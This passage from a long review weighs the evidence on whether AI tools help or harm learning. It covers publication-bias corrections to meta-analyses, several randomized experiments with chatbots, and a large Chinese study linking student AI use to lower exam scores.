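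This gives researchers a way to detect the bias, since small studies should not show larger effects than big ones. They usually begin with a funnel plot, which *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024) describes. The plot places each study by its effect and its standard error, a measure of how far chance could have moved the result. Without bias, the big studies cluster near the average and the small ones spread out evenly on both sides, forming a funnel shape. Bias leaves a gap on one side of the wide end, where the unpublished small studies with poor results would have been.

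Egger's test checks this picture numerically by measuring whether effects grow as studies get less precise. Trim-and-fill estimates how many studies are missing from the thin side of the funnel, adds mirror images of studies on the other side, and recalculates the average. *Do intelligent tutoring systems benefit K-12 students?* (2025) uses an older check, the fail-safe N, which is the number of unpublished studies it would take to overturn the conclusion. The fail-safe N offers little protection against exaggeration. In the example above there is an effect, so the conclusion that AI helps would survive even though the average is nearly three times too high.

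Correcting the average is harder than detecting the bias. One approach fits a line through the published studies and extends it to an imaginary study so large that chance plays no part. In the example, a straight line through 0.55 and 0.22 gives 0.07, well below the true value, while a curve based on the squared standard error gives 0.19, which is almost exactly right. Another approach, the selection model, estimates how much more likely significant results were to be published and reweights the studies accordingly. If significant results were five times as likely to be published, each published non-significant study is counted as about five.

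Since nobody knows which correction suits a set of studies, some researchers now run many models and average the results, giving more weight to models that fit the data better. František Bartoš, a statistician who helped develop this approach, and two colleagues applied it to the studies in Wang and Fan's paper within a week of its publication. *Adjusting for Publication Bias Reveals No Evidence for the Effect of ChatGPT* (Bartoš, Martinková and Wagenmakers, 2025) reports that the effects shrank greatly and the evidence for a benefit disappeared. According to a later meta-analysis, the corrected estimate was still 0.37 SD, which would be a useful gain if real. "No evidence" here means that researchers could not tell from these studies whether there was such a gain or none.

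These corrections may remove part of a real benefit when small studies show larger effects for a legitimate reason, such as closer supervision. They also cannot fix the results of a test that students took with ChatGPT open.

### What is left after correction

*Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Learning*, by Bartoš and colleagues, is the largest attempt to correct the whole literature for publication bias. It reanalysed 1,840 effect sizes from 67 meta-analyses and found strong evidence that the bias was severe. After correction, the average effect of AI on learning was 0.196 SD, about a third of the uncorrected figure. On the example exam, AI would add three marks instead of about nine.

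There are two kinds of uncertainty around those three marks. The 95% credible interval, from 0.000 to 0.323, is for the average effect across all studies, which is probably between zero and five marks. Its lower end is exactly zero because some of the models combined to produce it assume no effect. The 95% prediction interval, from −1.521 to 1.908, is for the effect in one new study. Even if researchers knew the average exactly, a particular use of AI in a particular place could turn out much better or worse.

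For one school, that could mean anything from a loss of 23 marks to a gain of 29. If the effects follow a bell curve, about four in ten would be negative. A head teacher deciding whether to buy an AI tutor would learn almost nothing from this except that the effect varies, and Bartoš and colleagues could not explain why. They found no type of study that showed consistent benefits. Results also differed little between studies published before and after 2023, which is surprising if modern chatbots are as much better than older software as most people suppose.

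The range probably exaggerates the risk to a real school. A tutoring program is very unlikely to lower an average class's score by 23 marks, and some of the extreme results must come from bad studies or badly matched tests. The pooled studies also cover different technologies and measure learning in different ways. Tuomi argued that such a mixture made the average by Deng and others meaningless, and the same objection applies to 0.196. I would treat the figure as good evidence that the published gains are inflated, but I wouldn't use it to judge what AI does in any particular classroom.

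Meta-analyses of a single subject avoid some of this mixing. *LLAMA LIMA* (Strohmaier, Bödefeld and colleagues, 2026) is a living meta-analysis of generative AI in mathematics, updated every two months. The November 2026 version covers 37 studies with 6,061 participants and finds an average gain of 0.52 SD (credible interval 0.32 to 0.72). Tests gave slight evidence against publication bias. Correcting for it anyway barely changed the average but widened the interval enough to reach zero.

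This is the strongest case for a benefit among the reviews, but the result depends heavily on how schools used the AI. The gain was 0.68 SD when both groups had a teacher and one also had AI, 0.21 when neither group had a teacher, and 0.09 when AI replaced the teacher. But only four studies tested replacement, and Strohmaier and colleagues warn that studies that differ in one respect usually differ in others.

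The average gain of half a standard deviation (SD) should be treated with caution. The 12 trials that randomly assigned individual students found a smaller gain, 0.35 SD, though the evidence that study design affects the result was inconclusive. Only three of the 37 studies gave a delayed test. Under the published inclusion criteria, studies had to measure mathematics performance, but students did not have to take the test without AI. The results also vary a good deal both between and within studies. By a rough calculation from the reported variation, about one new result in five would be negative, despite the average gain.

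The format allows the review to be revised as problems are found, whereas Wang and Fan's paper stayed in print for almost a year. In November, Strohmaier and colleagues removed one study because it used another team's data without acknowledgement, and a second because they had miscoded its control group. They also added five new studies. Together, these changes lowered the average from 0.57 to 0.52.

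Programming shows a sharper contrast between getting work done and learning from it. In *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning*, Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues (2026) found that AI raised programmers' productivity by 0.33 SD, while the effect on learning was 0.14 SD and not statistically significant. When they left out one study at a time, the learning estimate stayed between 0.06 and 0.21, and they found no sign of publication bias. The two averages come from separate analyses, so they do not prove that the same people worked faster while learning little. Still, the productivity effect was more than twice the learning effect, which is roughly what we would expect if getting work done and learning from it are distinct.

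| Meta-analysis | Average gain before correction (SD) | After correction for publication bias (SD) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wang and Fan: ChatGPT, learning performance (retracted) | 0.87 | 0.37 |
| Bartoš and colleagues: all AI, all subjects | about 0.6 | 0.20 |
| Strohmaier and colleagues: generative AI, mathematics | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| Maier and colleagues: generative AI, learning to program | 0.14 | 0.14 |

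Mathematics is the exception in this table, and it isn't clear why. Strohmaier and colleagues suggest that their review's narrower subject and stricter criteria for including studies may explain it. They also cite a 2026 meta-analysis of science, technology, engineering and mathematics by Boolzen and others, in which the corrected effect was only 0.076 SD. However, only four of the studies in that meta-analysis were about mathematics.

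### Would the harm reviews survive the same scrutiny?

Most of the studies behind the harm reviews would not meet the criteria Lawson and colleagues used. Those criteria excluded studies with badly matched control groups, and many of the harm studies have no control group at all. The criteria also excluded studies that measured learning by asking students about it. That rule applies to students' reports that ChatGPT hurt their learning as much as to reports that it helped, so it would remove the Indonesian survey from the 2024 review and much of Wang and colleagues' table.

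Publication bias could affect these reviews too, and it would be harder to detect. Funnel plots need effect sizes, and the harm reviews discussed here describe risks without pooling them. The bias could favour findings of harm, since a journal will be more interested in a study showing that ChatGPT erodes thinking than in one showing that it makes no difference. The choice of topic filters the evidence further, because a reviewer who searches for over-reliance will find papers by researchers who thought it worth writing about.

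Williamson's blog post *The Problem With Evidence Production on AI in Education*, on Code Acts in Education, describes Patrick O'Neill's audit of meta-analyses, which found that none of those examined provided a valid basis for its claims. Nobody seems to have audited the reviews of harms as thoroughly, so they may seem more reliable than they are.

Good studies are scarce on both sides. Stanford's SCALE initiative has counted only about 20 credible causal studies among more than 800 papers on AI in education, but it lists several times as many systematic reviews. Although the counts come from different dates, reviews have clearly been appearing faster than credible causal studies.

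Flawed studies weaken the two groups of reviews somewhat differently. A meta-analysis that reports a gain of 0.87 SD makes a claim about the size of an effect, so little of its conclusion remains if that figure is wrong. The harm reviews mostly make the more modest claim that a harm can happen, which may be true even if the surveys behind it are bad.

The corrected averages also don't rule out harm from over-reliance on AI, because they come mainly from studies in which a teacher or researcher chose an AI tool and built lessons around it. In 27 of the 37 mathematics studies, both groups had a teacher. A student who copies ten solutions from AI the night before a deadline may learn nothing, even if well-planned lessons with AI produce a sizeable gain. One good experiment, with a proper control group and a later test without AI, would be enough to show that this kind of harm is possible. Estimating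 how often it happens would take many more experiments, in the conditions where students actually use AI.

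## Do students learn less when AI helps with the work? The controlled experiments

Students sometimes learn less when AI helps with the work, but the most trustworthy evidence shows small losses, on tests taken within minutes of the work. In a fair number of experiments, researchers have randomly assigned people to work with or without a chatbot, then tested everyone without it. Four teams reported that the chatbot users did worse on that test. Two others, both in 2026, found that they did as well or slightly better. These results conflict less than they appear to, because some of the losses turn out to be smaller when examined closely and the experiments tested rather different abilities.

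### A thousand students in Turkey

In the best-known of these experiments, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues studied nearly 1,000 students in about fifty mathematics classes at a large high school in Turkey in the autumn of 2023. They reported the results in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2024), and the journal *PNAS* published them in 2025.

Each class had four 90-minute sessions on topics it had already covered. The teacher worked an example on the board, and the students did practice problems and then sat a closed-book exam in which every question closely resembled a problem they had just practised. Both the practice and the exam counted towards their grades.

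The classes differed only in the help they had during the practice period. One group had textbooks and notes. A second group had a plain chat window running GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time. The third had the same model with guardrails. The team's working paper *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* reproduces the guarded model's instructions, which included the solution to each problem, the mistakes students usually make, and a direction to give hints but never the full answer.

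| Marks out of 100 | Practice | Exam, minutes later, nobody has AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Textbooks and notes | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| Plain chatbot | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| Chatbot with guardrails | 64.5 | 31.7 |

The students with the plain chatbot scored 48% higher than the control group in practice but 17% lower on the exam (5.4 marks, or about 0.2 SD). The students with guardrails scored 127% higher in practice and about the same as the control group on the exam. The guardrails therefore seemed to prevent the loss, but the large gain in practice did not raise exam scores.

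GPT-4's mistakes do not seem to explain the loss, although it was unreliable at maths in 2023. When Bastani and colleagues asked it for the answer to each of the 57 practice problems ten times, it was right only 51% of the time. Students did worse in practice on the problems it tended to get wrong, but its reasoning errors had no detectable effect on their marks for the matching exam questions. This suggests that the students had not absorbed the faulty reasoning, and they had probably not absorbed any reasoning. The most common message to the plain chatbot was a request for the answer, and arithmetic errors, which a teenager should be able to catch, lowered practice marks about as much as logical errors did. A current chatbot would get nearly all of these problems right, but that would not help students learn if they copied the answers.

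Students with the plain chatbot did not realize they had learned less, and those with guardrails mistakenly thought the chatbot had helped them do better on the exam.

### Why the 17% is less certain than it looks

Bastani and colleagues gave the chatbots to whole classes, and Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues reanalysed the data in October 2026 to account for this. Students in the same class share a teacher, a timetable and classmates, so their results tend to be similar. A thousand students in 44 classes (the number in the main analysis) therefore provide much less information than a thousand students assigned individually.

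The original analysis allowed for this, but its method can understate the uncertainty when there are few classes. Only 13 classes had the plain chatbot, and six of those had teachers who taught no class in either of the other groups. Those six offered none of the same-teacher comparisons that the original analysis relied on.

Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues reanalyzed the results using two methods designed for small numbers of classes. The practice gains held up easily. The estimated exam loss was still 5.4 marks, but the plausible range now ran from a loss of 12 marks to a gain of 1.5. If the plain chatbot made no difference, chance would produce a gap that large about 11% of the time, compared with 2% by the original method. When they dropped the adjustment for teachers, the estimated loss fell to 2 marks.

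The plain chatbot may still harm learning. A loss of about five marks remains the best single estimate from the original model, and nobody has found an error in the data. But people often cite the 17% figure as an established fact, and data from one school with 44 classes cannot establish it. Students whose chatbot had guardrails scored five marks more on the exam than those with the plain chatbot, but that difference could also be due to chance, which weakens the case for guardrails.

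### Ten minutes with a chatbot

For *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,222 American adults online for three short experiments. They assigned people individually, which avoided the problem of assigning whole classes.

In the first experiment, 354 people worked through 15 fraction problems, starting with easy ones such as 5/6 − 1/3. One group had GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first 12. The researchers had given it the solutions, so a participant could type "answer?" and get one. The sidebar then disappeared without warning, leaving participants to do the last three problems alone. The control group did all 15 alone. Both groups saw the correct solution after a mistake and could skip any problem without losing pay. The researchers used skipping as their measure of giving up.

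On the last three problems, the AI group solved 57% and the control group 74%, a difference of 0.45 SD. The AI group skipped 20% of these problems and the control group 11%.

Much of that gap may come from how the researchers chose whose results to count. To leave out people who couldn't do fractions, they dropped anyone who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems. This worked in the control group, but people in the AI group who couldn't do fractions could pass by copying from the chatbot. As a result, the control group lost 43 of its 163 members and the AI group only 6 of its 191. These counts may include a few people who were dropped for failing an attention check instead.

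If the AI group had lost the same share of people as the control group, about 44 more of its members would have dropped out. If those 44 solved none of the last three problems, the rest of the AI group must have averaged about 75%, slightly better than the control group. That is the worst case, and the truth is probably less extreme, but the first experiment proves very little by itself.

Liu and colleagues recognised the flaw and repeated the experiment with 667 new people. This time everyone began with three easy problems without AI, and the researchers excluded those who got all three wrong. Together with the attention check, this removed 12% of the AI group and 13% of the control group. The researchers also gave the control group a sidebar showing solutions it had already seen, so that both groups would lose something from the screen before the final problems.

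The AI group now solved 71% and the control group 77%. The difference had fallen to 0.20 SD but was still larger than chance would usually produce. The difference in skipping, 10% against 7%, was small enough that it could be due to chance.

The third experiment used reading-comprehension questions from practice material for the SAT, an American college admission test. After exclusions, it had 168 participants, who answered five questions with or without GPT-5 and then three more without it. The AI group answered 76% of the last three correctly, compared with 89% for the control group, a difference of 0.42 standard deviations. The AI group also skipped more often (8% compared with 1%), although the researchers counted any answer given within five seconds as a skip, reasoning that nobody could have read the text that quickly.

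The second experiment gives the most reliable estimate, a loss of 0.2 SD, because it was the largest and its exclusions were even across groups. The loss happens to match the estimate from Turkey, and it is not trivial for ten minutes of help with fractions.

The evidence about giving up is weaker. The difference was clear in the flawed first experiment and in the small third one, but not in the second. Participants were paid $3.40 regardless of their answers, so they had little reason to persist with a fraction problem, and a student who needs the mark might persist longer. They did the final problems immediately after losing access to the AI, so we don't know whether either effect would have lasted until the next day.

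### Forty-five days later

In *ChatGPT as a cognitive crutch* (2025), Barcaui gave 120 business students at a Brazilian university two weeks to prepare a ten-minute talk on a topic in artificial intelligence. Half could use ChatGPT, and the other half could use notes, textbooks, library databases and ordinary web search. After 45 days, 85 of the students took a surprise test of 20 multiple-choice questions. The ChatGPT group got 57.5% right and the control group 68.5%, a difference of 0.68 SD.

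A loss of that size after six weeks would be alarming, but the study's design makes it hard to interpret. Each student prepared only one topic, but the test covered all of them equally, so most questions must have been about topics the student had met only in a classmate's talk, if at all. It is hard to see why preparing one topic with ChatGPT would lower a student's marks so much on the others.

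The students also took no test when they finished preparing, so the ChatGPT group may have learned less in the first place or forgotten faster. Barcaui argues that they forgot faster and illustrates this with curves of memory over time, but the curves assume that both groups started at 100%, and only the final points are data. Barcaui also didn't check whether the control group avoided AI, although secret use in that group would more likely have narrowed the gap between the groups than widened it.

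The ChatGPT group reported 3.2 hours of work and the control group 5.8. When Barcaui adjusted for this, the difference in scores fell from 1.1 points out of ten to 0.65. The adjustment is imperfect because ChatGPT was presumably the reason those students worked less. Still, it suggests that a good part of the loss came from studying less rather than from learning less per hour.

### Programmers and a new library

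For *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (January 2026), Shen and Tamkin asked 52 professional software developers to complete a task with a programming library they did not know, and randomly gave some of them an AI assistant. According to *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), a study of how AI changes the way people practise, the developers with the assistant scored 17% lower (0.74 SD) on a later test without it, and they had not finished the task significantly faster. Those who delegated the work to the AI scored lowest.

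Participants who used the AI seem to have learned less without saving much time. But the study had only 52 participants, and, as with the small studies in the meta-analyses, a significant result from so few people may well overstate the effect. If the groups were equal in size, the plausible range for the effect is roughly 0.2 to 1.3 SD.

The matching 17% figures are also a coincidence. The loss in Bastani and colleagues' experiment was about 0.2 SD, less than a third of the loss in this one, so the percentages can't be used to compare the harms.

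### Two experiments without a loss

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found that AI helped. They gave 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College in Vermont up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic (blockchain, carbon capture or the gene-editing method CRISPR) and write an essay on it. A randomly chosen half could use AI and had ChatGPT open in a browser tab, while the others could use the web but not AI. Everyone then took a short test without any aids and came back about a week later for an unexpected second test and essay.

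About 70% of the students with AI access used it. On the first test, students with access got 7.2 percentage points more right (0.28 SD) than the control group, which averaged 56.3%. A week later they were 3.9 points ahead (0.21 SD), with the control group averaging 50.0%. The tests had five and ten questions, so both gains were a little over a third of one question. Their second essays, which they wrote alone, were also better, by 0.24 SD.

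Both gains measured a week later fall slightly short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Contractor and Reyes have also lowered their estimate of how much of the immediate gain remained after a week, from about three quarters in the July 2026 version of their paper to about half in the October revision.

Cheating may explain some of the gain on the first test. Students with AI access were more likely to break the rules during that test, and when Contractor and Reyes excluded everyone who admitted to doing so, the gain fell from 0.28 to 0.15 SD. Nobody broke the rules on the second test a week later, so cheating did not distort that result, though it is less precise. The participants were strong students at a selective college where more than 80% already used AI, and they may have been better than most at benefiting from it.

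Unlike Barcaui, Contractor and Reyes also controlled how long students worked. Both groups worked for about 33 minutes, because they had little else to do in the laboratory. The AI users spent slightly less of that time writing and slightly more reading and searching. The experiment therefore shows what students learn from AI in a fixed amount of time. Students at home can stop when the essay is finished, so Contractor and Reyes do not conclude that wider use of AI would raise learning overall.

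The other experiment is much larger but provides less evidence about learning. Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, recruited 1,174 Argentine adults aged 25 to 45. Each received an email from an imaginary boss about a problem at a café, a delivery service or an appliance shop, and had to work out the cause from an attached report and propose a solution. A randomly chosen group had an assistant running on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. It raised scores by 1.24 standard deviations (SD) among people with little or no education after high school, and by 0.83 SD among the better educated.

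Everyone then answered a few questions without the assistant, for money. In the less educated group, people who had used the assistant scored 0.17 SD higher than those who had not. In the better educated group, the assistant's users scored only slightly higher, and the difference could be due to chance.

The questions, however, were about the problem participants had just worked on. Participants had to say what had caused it, interpret a figure from the report, and recall a fact. Doing well shows that they had paid attention to what the AI wrote, since people who had copied blindly would presumably have done badly, but not that they could diagnose the next business problem. Cruces and colleagues do not treat the questions as a general test of skill. They also estimate that 13% of the control group secretly used AI, which could have hidden a small effect in either direction.

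An older experiment from 2024, reported in *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, also found a benefit. Among 274 people working on mathematics problems, those who received help written by ChatGPT improved by 17%, compared with about 2% for those who received no help. This comparison group had less support than the students in Turkey who used textbooks or the participants in Liu and colleagues' study who saw worked solutions after each mistake.

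### Why do the results differ?

The table gives each effect in standard deviations, with a 95% interval where one is available. The intervals for the Turkish classes come from the reanalysis, and the one for Shen and Tamkin comes from the rough calculation above.

| Experiment | What the test without AI covered | Delay | Effect (SD) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bastani and colleagues, plain chatbot | Problems like those in practice | Minutes | −0.20 (−0.45 to +0.05) |
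| Bastani and colleagues, guardrails | Problems like those in practice | Minutes | −0.01 (−0.15 to +0.12) |
| Liu and colleagues, second experiment | More fraction problems | None | −0.20 (−0.36 to −0.03) |
| Liu and colleagues, third experiment | More reading questions | None | −0.42 (−0.73 to −0.11) |
| Barcaui | Concepts from all the topics | 45 days | −0.68 (−1.12 to −0.24) |
| Shen and Tamkin | The new programming library | After the task | −0.74 (−1.3 to −0.2) |
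| Contractor and Reyes, first test | Facts and concepts from the topic | Minutes | +0.28 (+0.04 to +0.53) |
| Contractor and Reyes, second test | Facts and concepts from the topic | One week | +0.21 (−0.01 to +0.44) |
| Cruces and colleagues, less educated | The problem they had just worked on | None | +0.17 |

Contractor and Reyes found an average gain of 0.19 SD (interval 0.08 to 0.29) across 14 other experiments that tested people without AI, so the losses are not typical of all experiments. Selective publication may have inflated that average, as it did in the meta-analyses, and many experiments in this field test customised tutors that most students do not have.

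The results differ partly because the AI took over different parts of the work. In Turkey and in the fraction problems, the test required people to do exactly what the AI had been doing for them. They would have learned to solve the exam problems by solving practice problems, so every answer they copied was practice they missed. At Middlebury, the AI could write the essay, but the test was about CRISPR or carbon capture, so a student who asked ChatGPT to explain CRISPR and read the explanation had prepared reasonably well. The Argentine test was easier still for someone who had relied on AI, because it returned to the problem they had just worked on.

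Learning also depends on what students do with the time AI saves. The Middlebury students had to stay, and they spent some of the time they saved on writing on reading instead, whereas Barcaui's students could stop early and did. Contractor and Reyes cite a study of Chinese secondary students in which AI users who spent as long on homework as other students got the same exam scores.

Neither explanation accounts for all the results by itself. Barcaui tested knowledge of concepts, as Contractor and Reyes did, and found a loss. Shen and Tamkin found a loss even though the AI did not clearly save time. With so few experiments that differ in so many ways, almost any two or three factors could be made to fit the results. A proper test would use a single task and randomly vary both what the AI may do and whether students can leave early, and none of these six teams did that.

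The experiments also provide little evidence about longer-term effects. The better-supported losses come from tests given within minutes, the gain lasted a week with some uncertainty, and only Barcaui's result comes from a later test. An immediate loss might disappear after the next lesson, or it might grow if each topic depends on the one before.

### Does it depend on how students use the AI?

Almost every team reports that the results depended on how people used the AI. In Liu and colleagues' second experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly used it to get answers, and they solved 65% of the final problems. The 27% who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, almost the same as the control group's 77%. Shen and Tamkin found that developers who asked the assistant to explain its code did better than those who delegated. Contractor and Reyes read their students' conversations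 with the AI and found that those who had mostly let it write for them handed in much better essays than the control group in the first session, but had no advantage a week later.

But the participants in these studies, like the Othello players, chose how to use the AI, so those who asked for hints may already have been better at the subject or more interested in it.

Liu and colleagues' figures show how strong this self-selection can be. The remaining 12% of the AI group said they had not used the AI at all, and they solved 89% of the final problems. The control group, which also worked without AI, solved 77%. Choosing not to use the AI can't have taught these people fractions, so they were probably better at them, or more determined, from the start. The three easy problems at the beginning had shown no significant difference between any of the groups, so a short pretest can miss this kind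 of difference.

Some of the groups are also tiny. At Middlebury, only about six students, or 9% of the AI users, let the AI write for them. In July, Contractor and Reyes had put 32% of the users in that category, so the result depends heavily on how they define it. After a week, those six or so students scored lower on the test than the control group, but the estimate is so imprecise that the difference could easily be chance.

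Better evidence comes from experiments that randomly steer people towards one way of using the same AI. Contractor and Reyes found six of these. In four, students steered away from just taking answers scored higher on a later test, by between 0.13 and 0.78 SD, though the reanalysis has since cast doubt on one of the four, the comparison of the two chatbots in Turkey. In the remaining two experiments, steering made no clear difference to what students learned. In one of them, written guidance persuaded students to paste fewer questions into the chatbot, but their exam scores did not rise. This is what we would expect if frequent pasting is partly a sign of students who would have learned little from the exercise anyway.

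## What happens to learning over months and years of ordinary use?

In the largest study of ordinary use, exam scores fell by about a fifth within six months of students starting to use AI. The students used AI on their own, without instructions, and the researchers followed some of them for three school years, so the study covers much that the experiments leave out. But the students were not randomly assigned to use AI, and parts of the result are hard to explain by AI alone.

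*The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026) covers 26,811 students in grades 7 to 12, about 90% of the secondary students in one county in central China. The county has more than a million people, a GDP per head of just under $6,000, and classes of 50 to 60. Its education bureau supplied 30 months of closed-book exam results in every subject, weekly homework scores, and the times when students opened and submitted each assignment online. Only students in grades 9 and 12 at the end of that period had records for all three school years.

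In a June 2025 survey, the bureau asked the students whether they used AI and when they had started. About 80% used it, up from almost none in 2022, and they mostly used general chatbots such as Doubao and DeepSeek.

### Comparing changes instead of scores

Strömberg and colleagues used difference-in-differences, a method that compares the change in one group with the change in another. They could not simply compare users with non-users, because students who take up AI may have been stronger or weaker from the start. Comparing each student's marks before and after would not work either, because some exams are harder than others. In this invented example, 100 is the average score of students who don't use AI.

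| | Month before starting | Six months later | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Started using AI | 102 | 84 | −18 |
| Never used AI | 98 | 95 | −3 |
| Difference | +4 | −11 | −15 |

The users' scores fell 18 points, while the non-users' fell 3, perhaps because the later exam was harder. Subtracting the non-users' change from the users' gives an estimated effect of −15 points. Comparing only the final scores would give −11, which understates the effect because the users started 4 points ahead.

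The real students started using AI in different months, so Strömberg and colleagues made this calculation separately for each starting month and then averaged the results. The comparison group was always the students who had still not used AI by June 2025.

The method assumes parallel trends, meaning that without AI the users' scores would have changed by as much as the non-users' did. Suppose the users in the example were losing interest in school and would have fallen 10 points anyway. AI would then have caused only 8 points of the loss, but the method's estimate would still be 15.

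Because nobody can observe what the users would have scored without AI, researchers can check whether the two groups' scores moved together before the start date. In this county they moved together almost perfectly, and the average scores of students who later used AI and those who never did differed by only about 0.2%. The groups were also similar in sex, family income and parents' occupations.

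### Better homework, worse exams

Six to ten months after starting, AI users scored an estimated 18% higher on homework than they would have without AI. Their average time per assignment had fallen from 64 minutes to about 45. On the monthly exams, which they took without AI, they scored 20% lower. The drop in exam scores grew for about six months and then levelled off.

That loss is 1.4 SD, enough to move a student from the middle of a class of fifty to about 46th place. It is this large partly because the researchers averaged each student's marks over seven to nine subjects, and such averages vary less between students than marks in a single subject. In mathematics alone, the loss was 22%, or 0.84 SD.

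That is still about four times the estimated loss in the Turkish experiment. Strömberg and colleagues call the two results comparable because the percentages are 20 and 17, but percentages are as poor a basis for comparison here as they were with the programmers. In *the 50 percent problem* (2026), an essay on the Chinese study, Benjamin Riley puts American students' loss in maths after the pandemic at about 0.25 SD, though he admits the comparison is rough.

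Homework times suggest that the loss came from students outsourcing their work to AI. Students without AI almost never finished an assignment in under 50 minutes, so Strömberg and colleagues classed AI users who finished faster than that as outsourcing their homework. Among students who had used AI for more than five months, 81% met this definition, and 50% finished in under 45 minutes, which the researchers called full outsourcing. Among all AI users, the shares were 58% and 34%. These fast finishers got high homework marks and very low exam marks. Among AI users with above-average homework marks, those with the highest tended to do worst in the exams, so a teacher or parent who looked only at homework would have been misled.

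The researchers inferred outsourcing from students' speed and marks because they did not see what students typed into their chatbots. It is also a little surprising that so few students without AI finished quickly, since teenagers copied from classmates long before chatbots existed.

### Students who kept up their homework time

Some AI users still spent 50 to 65 minutes on an assignment. They scored about the same in exams as non-users who spent that long, and higher on homework, which suggests they did use AI for it. Their exam marks were close to average before they started using AI, so they don't seem to have been unusually strong students.

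According to Riley, *The Economist* took this result as a sign that AI makes learning more productive for students who use it intelligently. Riley objects that comparing students with equal homework time leaves out the main harm, which is correct if AI harms students mostly by getting them to stop working. The comparison still suggests that an hour of homework with AI need not teach less than an hour without it, but it isn't good evidence that the hour with AI teaches more. One chart in the paper seems to show AI users doing better at the longest homework times, but Strömberg told Riley that only 20 AI users ever reached 75 minutes, each in a single month.

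The result also doesn't show that making the other students work longer would restore their marks. Those who kept up their homework time may have had watchful parents or a better idea of how to learn with AI. Strömberg and colleagues point out that if knowing how to learn with AI made the difference, students would need to be taught how to use the tool as well as made to spend the time.

### Who lost most?

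The estimated loss on monthly exams varied a good deal between subjects and students.

| Group | Change in monthly exam scores |
| --- | --- |
| Social sciences, such as politics and geography | −27% |
| Science and mathematics | −22% |
| English | −17% |
| Chinese | −9% |
| Grades 7 to 9 | −24% |
| Grades 10 to 12 | −17% |
| Boys | −22% |
| Girls | −18% |
| Top third before AI | −24% |
| Bottom third before AI | −16% |
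| AI use of up to one hour a week | −5% |
| AI use of five hours a week or more | −30% |

Boys reported using AI for more hours than girls did, which accounts for most of the gap between them. Teachers said older students did more of their work under supervision and faced tighter limits on AI, which may explain why they lost less. The result for high achievers is the most surprising, because people often assume that AI harms struggling students most.

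The loss rises steeply with hours of use, as we would expect if AI caused it or if students who were giving up on school turned to AI more. The hours also come from the same survey as the start dates.

### The 18% and 24% figures

The study's most quoted results are losses of 18% on the Gaokao, China's college entrance exam, and 24% on the Zhongkao, the exam for entry to senior high school. These apply only to students who had started using AI at least two years before the exams. Among all AI users, the average loss was about 7% on each exam. Since 22% of the candidates did not use AI, the average across all candidates would have fallen by 5 or 6%.

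The mistake is easy to make because the paper's abstract gives the two large figures without the average. Riley (2026) wrote in *The Penalty Students Pay for Using AI* that overall student performance on the high school exam fell by 24%, although the earlier essay correctly states the two-year condition in one passage. The World Bank's *A Warning Shot for Human Capital* also gives both figures without the condition.

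Strömberg and colleagues think the loss takes two years to develop because the entrance exams cover several years of material, most of which a student who started using AI in January 2025 had learned without it. This makes sense, but each student sits the exam once, so the researchers compared early starters with late starters rather than following the same students over time. The earliest starters also had larger losses on the monthly exams after only five months. Some of the gap between 7% and 24% may therefore come from who those students were or when they started, rather than how long they had used AI.

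The causal evidence is also weaker for these exams. There was no series of earlier entrance exams to compare, so the researchers measured each student's change from an ordinary school exam, a different kind of test, taken the month before the student started using AI. They give three reasons to trust the result anyway. The users and non-users who took the Gaokao had done equally well on the Zhongkao in 2022, before they could have used these tools. A separate analysis that adjusted for earlier scores found losses of 5 to 6%. The largest losses were in nearly the same subjects and among nearly the same students as on the monthly exams.

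The first two reasons support the average loss of about 7%. The third is less convincing, because anything else that lowered these students' politics marks on the monthly exams would probably have lowered their politics marks on the Gaokao too.

### Did AI cause the loss?

The students had to remember when they started using AI, which for some was more than two years earlier. Teachers told them to look up the registration dates in their apps, but nobody knows how many did. Strömberg and colleagues argue that wrong dates would not create a false loss. If students gave dates that were too late, their scores would have started falling before the reported date, and they didn't. If the dates were too early, perhaps because students registered an account and then ignored it, the loss would appear more slowly but end up just as large.

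That answer covers ordinary lapses of memory, but the earliest dates are harder to explain. Some students reported starting in September or October 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November. Yet the estimated loss after five months of use was largest in early 2023, at about 25%, and fell to 16% by June 2025, when the tools were far better. Strömberg and colleagues suggest that the loss shrank because students or teachers adapted. But it is unclear which chatbot the first group could have used that autumn. They may have counted an older homework app as AI, or something else may have lowered their marks.

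The 18% and 24% figures have the same problem. Students with two years of use by June 2025 must have started by June 2023, when few students in the county used AI and Doubao was still two months from launch.

Some event may also have both pushed students towards AI and lowered their marks. Gabriel Demombynes, who wrote the World Bank response, suggests that a parent might have left to work elsewhere, which is common in parts of China and tends to set children back at school. Getting a first smartphone could also have done both, since most students used AI through apps and a phone also gives them games and videos.

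Strömberg and colleagues reply that such events would also have happened to students who were not using AI, the great majority in 2022 and 2023. Only five non-users in the whole sample had their scores fall by more than 20% over six months. This is a good reason to doubt that outside events explain the whole loss. Demombynes accepts this argument but thinks outside events may explain a small part. The figure is slightly odd, because one might expect illness, bereavement or loss of interest to produce more than five such falls among so many teenagers.

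The researchers also checked whether the exams had changed, since teachers might have written easier ones for classes with many AI users. On county-wide exams, where every school used the same questions, the loss was about 23%. Non-users' scores also did not depend on how many of their classmates used AI.

The size of the loss is the hardest part to explain. AI users saved between 2.2 and 2.8 hours of homework a week, only 5 to 6% of their total study time, yet they lost 20% of their marks. Strömberg and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch and suggest that homework teaches more per hour than most other study because it makes students practise recalling what they know. They also suspect that students who outsource their weekend assignments outsource smaller weekday tasks as well, and then get less out of lessons. These explanations are plausible, but the homework data cover only the main weekly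 assignments.

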